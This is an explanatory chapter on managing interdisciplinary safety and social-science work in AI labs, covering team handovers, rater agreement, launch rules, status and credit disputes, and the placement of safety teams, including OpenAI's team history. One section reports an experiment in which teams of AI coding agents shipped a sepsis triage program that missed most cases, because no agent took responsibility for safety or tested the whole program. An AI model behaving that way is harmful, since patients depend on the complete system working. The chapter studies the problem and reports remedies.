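When specialists work in separate teams, someone often has to explain each team's work to the others. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) examined 79 job postings and interviewed 14 people in responsible AI jobs. Fourteen of the postings were for researchers in fields such as law, philosophy and social science, who would do research, assess AI systems and act as a "liaison and translator" between research, product, policy and legal teams.

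A good translator catches misunderstandings as well as passing on messages. If the psychologist talks about dependence, the engineer may think of hours spent with the chatbot, because the company already records those. The translator has to notice this and ask the psychologist which of the chatbot's replies would worry her. The translator may also have to tell her that the engineer's test covers only single conversations, so it can't detect a habit that develops over months.

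Employers wanted these researchers to know some programming and data analysis as well as research methods, law and policy, and to be good at bringing people together. Interviewees told Rismani and Moon that such people were very difficult to recruit. Those already in the role included someone with a law degree and a background in statistics. By contrast, only a few of the eight postings for engineers mentioned excellent communication skills. If engineers don't have to learn to explain their work, these researchers have to do more of the explaining for them.

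The study is a good guide to what employers in North America and Europe wanted between 2020 and 2022, but it did not measure whether projects with translators produced better results. Translators can also become a bottleneck, like the liaisons between the two groups in the earlier staffing example. One sign of this is that the psychologist and the engineer can't describe each other's main concern when the translator is away. A leader can reduce this risk by having the translator help the two write a plan that both can read and correct.

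### Handing over a plan with AI LEGO

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better planning document could improve a handover. They first interviewed eight people who worked on AI products in mixed teams. All eight thought someone with technical expertise should draft the first plan, but five described problems when the plan went to colleagues such as designers and product managers. Some plans were too technical, and others were scattered across several documents.

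AI LEGO is a web tool in which a developer describes a planned system in blocks, one for each stage of development, covering matters such as the problem, training data, model and tests. Colleagues then review each block using a question, such as whether the chosen measures are enough to judge success. In the full version, reviewers can also create imaginary people whom the system might affect, and GPT-4 simulates their reactions to the plan.

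Wu and colleagues divided 18 practitioners into six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer. Each developer wrote plans for three systems adapted from real AI incidents. The product manager and the designer then separately reviewed the plans for design choices that could cause harm. Every team used three tools in turn: Google Docs with a table for listing harms, AI LEGO with only the stage questions, and the full version with the imaginary people. Participants had about 15 minutes for each plan.

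Reviewers found an average of 1.9 problems using Google Docs, 3.7 using the stage questions and 5.6 using the full version. Two of the researchers rated the problems without knowing which tool the reviewers had used. Their median rating of how likely the harm was, on a four-point scale, rose from 2 with Google Docs to 3 with the stage questions and 3.25 with the full version. Their severity ratings did not differ significantly.

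The comparison supports giving a handover more structure, at least among people who don't talk to each other. The team members were strangers who took part in separate sessions, so a designer who didn't understand the plan couldn't ask the developer. In a real team, a ten-minute conversation might produce some of the same gain. Nobody built the planned systems, so the count covers plausible harms rather than faults that later proved real. Some of the ideas may have come from GPT-4, and one designer was uneasy about this because they couldn't tell which harms were real or important without doing their own research.

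A lab can try the main idea without special software. The engineer building the dependence test could describe each stage in plain language: where the conversations come from, what counts as a bad reply, who labels them and how the score will affect the release. The psychologist would then answer one question about each stage before the engineer writes any code.

### When an expert's method does not fit the product

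Even a clear handover can fail if the expert's method doesn't suit the new setting. Ren and colleagues interviewed an engineer who also did red teaming on a therapy chatbot. His company had invited psychologists to guide the chatbot's training. He said they could make suggestions but were unfamiliar with how generative AI worked.

The difficulty arose with psychological scales, the questionnaires that clinicians use to assess a person's condition. The engineer saw nothing wrong with the scales, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot sent them one. People with possible psychological problems tended to be impatient with the chatbot, and long assessments could make some of them anxious or resistant, so the team shortened the scales.

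Shortening a scale may solve the engineer's problem but change what the scores mean. Researchers learn what a score means by giving the same questions to many people under similar conditions. If a chatbot asks fewer questions, the old cutoff for "severe" may no longer identify the same people. A psychologist would need to test the short version before anyone relied on it, which is hard to arrange if her part of the project ended with the original advice.

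This is one engineer's account. The psychologists might say, for example, that a chatbot should not have been giving the assessment at all. The company also used clinical skill in another way, arranging for a counsellor to follow up when a user showed signs of distress during testing. Ren and colleagues conclude that expertise in ordinary therapy doesn't transfer directly to AI therapy, and they recommend research with users. The case also gives team leaders a reason to have the psychologist and the engineer watch early users together, while both can still change the design.

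### Turning a psychologist's concept into a test

In the invented project, the psychologist first has to define "encourages dependence" so that a reader can recognise it in a conversation. She might count a conversation if the chatbot presents itself as a replacement for the user's friends or family, or discourages the user from contacting them. The engineer collects 200 conversations, and two clinicians label each one "yes" or "no" without seeing each other's answers.

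| | Clinician B: yes | Clinician B: no |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinician A: yes | 40 | 15 |
| Clinician A: no | 15 | 130 |

The clinicians agree on 170 of the 200 conversations, or 85%. Some of this agreement could be luck. Each clinician says yes to 55 conversations (27.5%) and no to the other 145 (72.5%). Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 60% of the time, since 0.275² + 0.725² ≈ 0.601. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

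κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. No minimum value is universally accepted. The two raters in the AI LEGO study initially scored 0.51 for severity and 0.64 for likelihood, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Wu and colleagues called this fair to moderate agreement. The raters then discussed their differences and wrote a grading guide.

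With an agreement score of 0.62, the clinicians' disagreements could still affect a release. If the lab counts only the conversations that both clinicians marked, the chatbot encourages dependence in 20% of all conversations. If it counts those that at least one clinician marked, the figure is 35%. With a limit of 25%, the model would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so the team should choose the rule before it sees the results.

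A much lower kappa would suggest that the clinicians were applying the definition differently. The engineer should then wait before training a program to copy their labels, because the program would learn an inconsistent rule. The low value would not show which clinician was right or whether the chatbot was safe. To find the cause, the team would have to read the disputed conversations. The definition may be vague, the conversations may contain too little context, or the clinicians may hold different views of what healthy reliance looks like, which more engineering can't settle.

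The table is more informative than kappa alone. If clinician A had said yes in 28 of the 30 disputed cases, kappa would still be about 0.63, but the table would show that A has a lower threshold than B. Kappa can also be low because a behaviour is rare. Suppose both clinicians say yes to only five conversations and no to 165, and disagree on the other 30, again with each saying yes to half. They still agree on 85%, but chance agreement is now 82% and kappa falls to about 0.17. The team would need more examples of the behaviour before it could tell how well the clinicians recognise it.

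High agreement doesn't prove that the test measures dependence, because two clinicians with the same training may make the same mistake. The psychologist should therefore stay involved after the engineer has automated the labelling. She can read a sample of the program's labels for each new model, because a new model may express the same behaviour in words that the program hasn't processed before.

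### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Dividing a project into modules, parts that people can build and check separately, lets specialists work at the same time. But the complete system can still fail even if every module passes its own check. In a test for user dependence, for example, the psychologist's definition may be sound and the engineer's code may follow it exactly, but the test conversations may be too short for dependence to appear. Whoever chose them may have assumed that someone else would check whether they were suitable.

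Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. This can happen even when nobody is careless. One red teamer at a social media company told Ren and colleagues that the four people on his team each monitored a different list of keywords. Their discussions covered only those words. Under that arrangement, no one is responsible for catching a harmful comment that uses none of them.

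Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, found similar reasoning among 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think they had the power, ability or responsibility to address the questions in responsible AI guidelines. They worked on modules that would pass through many hands, and often believed that the people who worked on them earlier or later should deal with harm.

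The engineers had a point, since someone who writes a general tool for recognising faces can't foresee every use of it. But the customer who builds it into a product may not know its weaknesses, so each can reasonably hold the other responsible. Interviews like these are good evidence of how people explain their responsibilities, though they can't show how much harm results. Widder and Nafus suggest asking people to take responsibility for what they can see and influence from their own position, including their dealings with the people who supply them or use their work. In the dependence project, the engineer would have to tell the psychologist, without being asked, that the test contained only short conversations.

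### An experiment with teams of AI agents

In a November 2026 experiment, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues measured the effect of dividing work in this way by comparing a single AI agent with a team of nine (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor. In the basic team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight coding agents, which shared files but couldn't send one another messages. All nine ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five Anthropic models.

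One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient.

No program could meet both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program had to catch at least 27 to reach 95%. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

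(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A program that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it could catch no more than half of the sepsis cases. The agents had to choose between the goals, and Srinivasan and colleagues measured how far they favoured safety by the share of cases the agents' program caught.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's average safety score was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which amounts to 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

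A team whose score fell only slightly could still be unsafe. With Sonnet 4.6, the best remedy raised the team's score by 19 points, well above the single agent's score, so the single agent had also been missing many cases. More capable models did not always lose more. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest fall, about three points, while the other models fell by 12 to 17.

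Several familiar management remedies failed on the sepsis task. Having specialist agents, fellow coders or the manager review each module before accepting it didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

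Appointing a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it change any file, including those written by other coders. This was effective with three models but uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, which the manager wrote before dividing the work. With Mythos Preview, the combination raised the team's score by 84 points, so the basic team must have been missing at least 84% of the sepsis cases.

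To find out why, the researchers had another model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to correct it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to four when the researchers statistically controlled for the three behaviours. The safety document seemed to work by making agents more cautious in their own modules, without making them test the whole program more often.

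The evidence that the remedies worked is stronger than the evidence for why they worked. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, but they only observed the behaviours, which might accompany a better program without causing it. The model that read the records also had each program's score, though it had to support its judgements with quotations. In the recommender task, these behaviours explained only about 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that result could have been due to chance. Combining the lead and the document was still the most reliable remedy in that task, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

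The "safety score" also reflects a value judgment. A program that catches nearly every case must exceed the budget, and the experiment treats the single agent's balance between these goals as the standard. A hospital might choose a different balance. This matters to a lab under commercial pressure because a safety lead with real authority will sometimes choose the slower or more expensive option. If a manager appoints a safety lead but expects the cost and schedule to stay the same, the lead probably has little authority.

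### What may carry over to people

The experiment divided work among copies of one model, so it tested the effects of narrow tasks and missing ownership without the differences in vocabulary and training that make mixed teams difficult. Human engineers would probably talk to each other even if their manager gave them no chat channel. They remember earlier failures, and some would feel guilty about ignoring a patient. But unlike the agents, they can also get tired, fear their manager or hold shares whose value depends on the launch. The 59-point figure therefore can't predict how a human team would perform.

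The basic mechanism is more likely to carry over. John Darley and Bibb Latané's bystander experiments, published in 1968, found that people were slower to help in an apparent emergency when they believed others had also heard it. An engineer with a narrow assignment and a deadline may likewise notice a problem in another module and assume that the module's owner knows. A lab could, with little effort, name one person who must test the complete result and may change any part of it. Telling everyone that safety is their responsibility takes even less effort, but it failed in the experiment, and a human team could easily mistake it for a real assignment.

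Giving a human safety lead the authority to change colleagues' work may be harder than giving it to an AI one. The coding agents had no careers to protect and no reason to resent a colleague who rewrote their files, but an engineer may resist changes from a psychologist who can't write code. The psychologist may also need an engineer's help to make the changes. The leader should explain the safety lead's authority before the work begins, and should separately settle who may stop a release.

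### Responsibility for research done by AI agents

The experiment applies most directly to research teams that already include AI agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the trend is more informative than the exact share. Claude's share of the company's code is much higher, because an agent can write code for a project that a person leads.

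OpenAI said in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still choose the research priorities. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

Both companies leave responsibility with people, at least in general terms. But "human supervision" could mean that a researcher reruns the main experiment, or that she reads a summary written by the agent that did the work. If she supervises 20 agents in an eight-hour day, she has an average of 24 minutes for each. She may spend that time checking each agent's module and never test whether the modules work together.

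A lab can make the assignment more specific by naming one person on each project who answers for the complete result. In the dependence project, that person would run the finished test on fresh conversations, read some of them with the psychologist and make sure someone had resolved the clinicians' disagreements. An agent could serve as safety lead and do much of the checking, as one did in the experiment, but the named person would still need enough time to repeat part of it. If nobody on the project can say who last ran the whole test or what they found, the named person probably isn't doing the job.

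## Settling disagreements between disciplines

The person responsible for a project's result will eventually face two specialists who can't agree. Suppose a social scientist says her study found a problem and an engineer says it didn't. The engineer may distrust her kind of evidence, need an answer sooner than she can give one, think little of social scientists, or resent sharing credit with her. Any of these can sound like an argument about method, so a manager may spend a month on a bigger study when the actual dispute is over authorship.

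A few questions help to identify the cause of a disagreement between disciplines. If three more weeks would satisfy both people, they are working at different speeds. If an engineer rejects a colleague's finding but would accept it from another engineer, the problem is status. If the argument calms down once they agree whose name goes first on the paper, it was about credit. If none of these applies, they probably disagree about what counts as proof.

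### What ethics staff have told researchers

Three interview studies describe these conflicts from the perspective of people who do ethics or responsible AI work in technology companies. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and observed their meetings and events. Most of the interviewees had a strong background in computing. Their colleagues believed that the most able people rise to the top, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. Ethics staff often responded with checklists and software, which suited those beliefs. Metcalf and colleagues worried that such tools would make ethics look like a finished task.

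Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven were volunteering outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on their projects alone. Most said they had no measure that captured the value of their work.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning staff outside responsible AI. Ethics staff found their colleagues mostly friendly but had little authority and had to win people over one at a time. Launch dates, performance targets and frequent reorganisations made their work harder. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

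These studies mostly record one side of the conflict, and an engineer might describe the same meetings differently. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements. Companies have also changed since these studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, confirms that this work is still short of time and support, but reports more formal roles since 2023. One study it cites interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found they thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Specialists with too little time therefore remain common, though lone volunteers are probably less typical than in 2019.

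### A benchmark score against 30 interviews

Suppose a lab plans to sell an assistant for people in debt. On Monday an engineer reports that it answered 94% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, above the team's target of 90%. A social scientist has interviewed 30 people who tried the prototype, and she thinks it isn't ready. Six of them forgot to mention overdue rent, and the assistant didn't ask. It told them to pay off their credit cards first, which was reasonable given what they had typed but could have led to their eviction. The product manager wants to know by Friday whether it's ready.

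The engineer reasonably objects that six people prove very little. Even if the 30 were a random sample of future customers, six cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 37% (a 95% confidence interval), and people who volunteer for interviews are not a random sample. The social scientist correctly replies that the benchmark could never have found this fault, because each of its questions contains all the relevant facts. The assistant answers such questions well, but some people leave facts out. The product manager still cannot tell from either finding how many customers would get dangerous advice.

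One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that when they recommended fairness-measurement tools to engineers, the engineers asked what score counted as a pass: "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer. A former intern said his team had to show that leaving a harmful part of the platform alone would cost the company more than restraining it. He didn't think he saw any evidence that concrete while he was there. Rakova and colleagues heard that companies gave qualitative work low priority partly because engineering teams often lacked the skills for it.

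The argument becomes easier to settle once the product manager lists the team's options for Friday. The team could launch the assistant as it is, launch a version that first asks about rent and other debts, or delay. They can then design a test to decide between these options.

On Tuesday the team recruits 200 people online, gives each a description of a household with several debts, and has them ask for advice in their own words. Half use the current version and half use the new version with the extra question. Before anyone sees a result, the engineer, the social scientist and the product manager sign a short rule. If the current version gives dangerous advice to no more than 5% of people, it launches. If only the new version meets that limit, it launches instead. If neither does, the team delays the launch.

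By Thursday evening, 14 of the 100 people using the current version have received dangerous advice, compared with 4 of the 100 using the new one, so the team launches the new version under the rule. The engineer has the number he wanted, the team used the interviews to decide what to count, and the product manager has an answer by Friday. Anyone who now argues that 14% is tolerable, or that 4% is too many, has to admit they have changed their mind.

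However, the rule settled less than it seems to. Four cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 10%, so the three should also have agreed whether the estimate or the top of that range had to be 5% or lower. If the measured rate stayed at 4%, the team would need to test nearly 2,000 people to bring the top of the range down to 5%, and it couldn't test that many by Friday. The participants were also role-playing someone else's debts, and a person who is afraid to open letters from their own landlord may tell the assistant even less than they did.

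The team also can't settle whether 5% is the right limit by collecting more data. The engineer may compare the assistant with the bad advice people already get from friends. The social scientist may think no company should sell advice that puts one customer in 25 at risk of losing their home. They may also disagree about what should happen if the test isn't ready by Friday. The choice between launching and waiting determines whether the person who sees a danger has to prove it or the person who wants to sell has to show that the product is safe. Someone with authority has to make these decisions and give reasons for them.

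A manager can recognise a disagreement about what counts as proof when each side attacks the other's method but can't name a result that would change its own mind. Agreeing on a rule beforehand takes this team most of a week, including tedious bargaining over the limit. It can also narrow people's attention. If the assistant insulted people who had missed a payment, nobody should have to ignore this because the rule covered only dangerous advice. The rule has failed if someone proposes a new limit after seeing the numbers and the others accept it.

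### Different working speeds

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a tutoring product makes students give up sooner on hard problems. She needs to follow the students for eight weeks, but the engineers update the model every two weeks. By the time she reports her results, the version the students started with is four updates old. The engineers call her study obsolete and she calls them reckless, although neither side doubts the other's competence.

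This conflict can be recognised when people complain more about a finding's timing than its content. An ethics specialist with a background in philosophy told Ali and colleagues that early involvement would prevent most of teams' anger about late suggestions, and wondered why teams came to ethics review so late. They may have done so partly because they had little reason to come earlier. Rakova and colleagues found that short development schedules steered people towards goals they could reach and measure quickly.

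The psychologist could start before the design is final and ask a question that will still matter when the design changes, such as whether students give up sooner when a tutor offers the full solution first. Her early work may be wasted if the lab cancels the product. She could also give a provisional answer after two weeks, but colleagues may treat it as final. The lab could instead keep one version unchanged for the students in her study, but engineers would have to maintain it, and those students would miss later improvements, possibly including safety fixes.

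Reorganisations especially disrupt slow work. One intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses in three months, and that he couldn't access the knowledge he needed to avoid repeating old projects. A manager who approves an eight-week study should therefore name someone who will still want the result if the team changes.

### Status, titles and pay

Suppose a linguist warns that the people rating a model's answers mark Nigerian English as rude, so the model will learn to avoid it. The team doesn't act on the warning. Two weeks later an engineer shows a chart of the same pattern, and the team rewrites the raters' instructions that afternoon. The chart may have been better evidence. But if the team regularly acts on specialists' objections only after an engineer repeats them, it is giving engineers more weight because of their status. A manager can check for this by reading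 a few months of meeting notes.

Metcalf and colleagues found that people sometimes presented engineers as the best judges of whether a hypothetical harm was realistic, which left engineers free to dismiss it. Engineers know best what a system can do, but they have no special knowledge of what someone like a jealous ex-husband might do with it.

Some ethics staff change how they speak to product teams. One told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with these teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. This probably gets her into more meetings, but it makes it awkward to raise harms to people who never bought the product. A person's background can add to the disadvantage of working in a low-status field. One woman of colour described colleagues who thought it acceptable to tear people down, and said she had to answer them diplomatically.

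Job titles may widen or narrow the gap between fields. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, call many of their researchers and engineers "members of technical staff". The shared title hides rank and avoids dividing people who have ideas from people who write code, so a new employee may find it easier to challenge a senior one. But the word "technical" can still leave out a linguist whose title is "policy analyst". Rismani and Moon sorted responsible AI jobs into seven occupations, with technical researchers in one and researchers in policy, design and social science in another. They also cite Raji and others, who argue that computer science is valued well above the liberal arts even in fairness research.

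That argument supports the idea of a status gap but doesn't show that titles cause it. None of the three interview studies compares companies that use different titles or compares salaries across fields. A lab can easily change a title and see whether anything improves, but it shouldn't expect much if the linguist still has no authority to make decisions.

A stronger remedy is to give the linguist authority over a specific decision. For example, the lab could require her approval for the raters' instructions and have any manager who overrules her record the reason. Engineers will sometimes have to wait for her, and she will sometimes be wrong. Equal pay would also raise her standing, but it is expensive. Labs compete much more for machine-learning researchers than for linguists, so a lab that wants equal salaries must pay linguists far above their market rate or risk losing its researchers.

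### Credit and promotion

A manager should suspect a dispute over credit when people who used to share data and drafts freely stop doing so, especially around the time a paper takes shape. Suppose a biologist spends four months writing and grading questions for a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A machine-learning researcher builds the software and writes the paper, and the draft credits the biologist only in the acknowledgements. The biologist then takes days to answer questions about the data and finds fault with every chart, which the researcher puts down to biologists being pedantic.

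A paper on a large model may have hundreds of authors, so readers learn little from a name in the middle of the list. Labs often add a contribution list, which groups people by their part of the work or by rank, such as "core contributor" and "contributor". This helps a future employer see what someone did. But the headings tend to follow how the model was built, and an economist who persuaded the team to drop a misleading measure may not fit under any of them. The three interview studies didn't test whether such lists reduce disputes. One of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that privacy rules can stop researchers from publishing work based on product data, so they may get no recognition for it. This may discourage them from taking on real product problems.

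The biologist and the researcher could agree on authorship before they start and revisit the agreement if the work changes. They might share first authorship. Agreeing early involves some awkward bargaining before anyone knows who will do the most. Generous teams may also end up with author lists so long that being on one means little.

Promotion probably matters more than authorship to people who plan to stay at a company. When Metcalf and colleagues attended meetings of ethics staff, the discussion nearly always turned to how to get some measure of ethics into annual reviews. Volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study had trouble fitting their work into performance evaluations, and some interviewees said their companies rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. Ali and colleagues found that promotions depended on launches and performance targets, so people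 could hurt their careers by doing a careful check that delayed a launch.

Because the three studies agree, they are good evidence that staff saw their incentives this way. But they didn't compare teams before and after a company changed its promotion rules, and controlled experiments of any kind are rare in this field. Deng and colleagues found two among their 161 studies. They also found some recent cases in which good documentation of model tests counted towards employees' performance targets, though persuasive objections in meetings are harder to count than documents.

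A lab could ask candidates for promotion to describe a decision that their advice changed, and have a colleague from another field confirm it. A delayed launch would count if the reasons were good at the time, even if the feared harm never appeared. This would take up reviewers' time and give specialists a reason to object to everything. Reviewers would therefore have to judge the quality of the advice, which is difficult when none of them knows the field.

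### Whether some friction is useful

A manager who removes every source of conflict may also remove something valuable. A team can be peaceful because its social scientist has given up. Metcalf and colleagues recall Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The engineers and managers had followed their procedures and largely agreed with one another. Vaughan concluded that they had together come to see the situation in a way that let them carry on, although they kept seeing evidence that something was wrong.

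Research on teams gives little support to the idea that arguing improves their work. Researchers distinguish relationship conflict, which is personal, from task conflict, which is about the work. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that both kinds were associated with worse performance, although textbooks used to claim that task conflict helped. de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, combined 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found almost no average relationship between task conflict and performance.

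The newest such analysis, *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026), gives the earlier correlations between task conflict and performance as −0.23 in 2003 and −0.01 in 2012, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even the larger one would account for only about 5% of the differences in performance between teams (0.23²). Yuan and colleagues reach a conclusion less favourable to conflict than the 2012 result. According to *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, a summary from Yuan's university (UIC Business), disagreements about tasks, personal relations, procedures and status all undermine teams.

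These averages leave some room for useful disagreement. De Wit and colleagues found better results for task conflict where it was less closely tied to personal conflict, in top management teams, and in studies that measured financial results or decision quality. Judging whether a model is safe to sell is more like those decisions than like routine output. Much of the research is also correlational, so the averages may partly reflect failing teams having more to argue about. The greater difficulty for a lab is that measures of conflict can't easily detect unspoken objections, so a team whose social scientist has stopped objecting may look harmonious.

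How a team handles disagreements may matter more than how many it has. DeChurch and colleagues (2013) found that how teams handled conflict explained a further 13% of the variation in their performance, after accounting for the amount of conflict. One way to handle disagreements better is to have each specialist write down a view and the best reason for it before a meeting, so that the first confident speaker doesn't set everyone else's opinion. This takes each person perhaps half an hour, and some will raise objections only because they feel they should.

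A manager should worry if the social scientist raises doubts in private messages but never in meetings, or if nobody can remember when she last changed a plan. It is then worth asking her privately what she would object to if she thought objecting would make a difference.

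## Placing safety and social-science teams in the organisation

A lab's leaders have to decide whom its safety and social-science teams report to, and how closely those teams work with the people who build and sell the product. Reporting lines matter because a psychologist takes a greater risk in criticising a product manager who is also her boss. The evidence comes mostly from company announcements, leaked memos and former employees. Studies comparing placements in AI labs are hard to find, so much of the case for and against each placement rests on reasoning about incentives.

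### Five places to put a team

Suppose a lab plans to launch a voice assistant for teenagers in ten weeks, and one of its psychologists suspects that the assistant will keep some of them talking until two in the morning. Her ability to investigate this and act on what she finds depends on her place in the organisation.

A safety or social-science specialist might belong to a central team that serves or checks many products, under a manager who is also a specialist. She hears about a product when its team sends it for review, perhaps three weeks before launch, but she may remember that another product had the same problem last year. Her manager sets her priorities and recommends her pay, so the product manager can't easily punish her for bad news. She can delay the launch only if the lab has made her team's approval compulsory. Central teams often develop backlogs, and product teams learn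 to avoid the wait by asking narrow questions or calling a new feature an update. Central teams are also easy to close, because their whole cost appears on one line of the budget while the benefits are spread across other people's products.

A specialist embedded in the product team would hear about the assistant in its first week and see the usage records every day. She might get a bedtime reminder added just by asking the engineer at the next desk. But the product manager decides her tasks and her bonus, and he may ask her to write help pages instead when the project falls behind. She can persuade her colleagues but can't stop them. Only her team may hear her doubts, so a psychologist working on the homework product may never learn that they are dealing with the same problem. The lab can give her a second manager from her own field who has a say in her promotion, although the two managers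 will then compete for her time.

If the lab puts safety and research under one head, a psychologist on the safety team can see training plans and ask for changes before training starts, when they are easy to make. That head sets priorities and pay for both groups and can stop the work of either. But the head also has to deliver the next model on time, so stopping work on that model would delay the head's own project.

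A dispute between two teams usually goes up to the first manager they share. With a separate central team, that may be the chief executive, who hears from two people of similar rank. In a merged group, it is the shared head, who can settle the dispute in an afternoon without anyone above her knowing about it. This saves a lot of time if her decision is right, but nobody else is in a position to notice a mistake.

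A semi-independent institute has its own name, leader and research programme, but the lab funds it. The psychologist could follow thousands of teenagers for a year there and publish what she found. The lab decides which data she may use, though she will probably get more than a university researcher would. The institute's leader sets her priorities, but the lab still pays her. She can't stop the launch, and the product team has no duty to read her report. The institute can produce good research that has no effect on the product, or the lab's lawyers can edit its findings until they are harmless to the lab.

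A researcher could also report to a committee of the board. The directors would set her priorities and pay, and the committee might have the power to stop any release. But its information tends to come from the managers it is supposed to check, and it typically fails by approving whatever they choose to show it. Directors with other jobs also meet only occasionally, and a board committee is too senior to be a practical route for a small product change such as a bedtime reminder.

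At OpenAI, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs a board committee of this kind, the Safety and Security Committee. According to Fortune (2025), Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at an AI policy non-profit and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, was "cautiously optimistic" about it, particularly if it could hire staff. Staffing matters because a committee without staff has to rely on information from management. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has since added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board, calling him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. An expert director can ask better questions but still needs someone to check the answers.

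### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has the longest public record. In July 2023 it set up Superalignment, a research team with four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both men resigned and OpenAI broke up the team.

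OpenAI said it was integrating the team's long-term research more deeply into its other research. Leike posted that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. The two explanations are compatible. A team that studies future systems has no product to launch, so it depends heavily on senior people who believe in it, and this one lost both its leaders within days. After more researchers left that summer, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its record of providing safe systems and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. This reply was about the company's products and left unclear who was now doing the long-term research.

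OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. He wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, and that no frontier lab was ready. The team's economists moved to the company's new chief economist, and the other members went to various teams. Economists probably lose little by working for an economist, but an adviser who judged the whole company's readiness is harder to place, because any team she joins is part of what she was judging.

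Some of that team's projects passed to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI had created a month earlier under Joshua Achiam and which lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the group's seven members had gone to other teams and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". In Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the reassignments and described the change as routine in a fast-moving company.

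How much was lost when Mission Alignment closed depends on what the team did, and accounts differ. Platformer describes a team that promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Ropek quotes the company's own description of work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Gizmodo calls the team an apparent successor to Superalignment. Seven people could hardly have replaced a research programme with a fifth of the company's computing power, so it seems more likely that the team explained and promoted the mission. If so, its closure is fairly weak evidence about the state of technical safety research. Achiam, who had kept a title but no team, may not have had much to do, and he resigned five months later.

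### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and head of alignment, and made her vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the post. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff, quoted by Zeff in Wired. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also said in a public statement, carried in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

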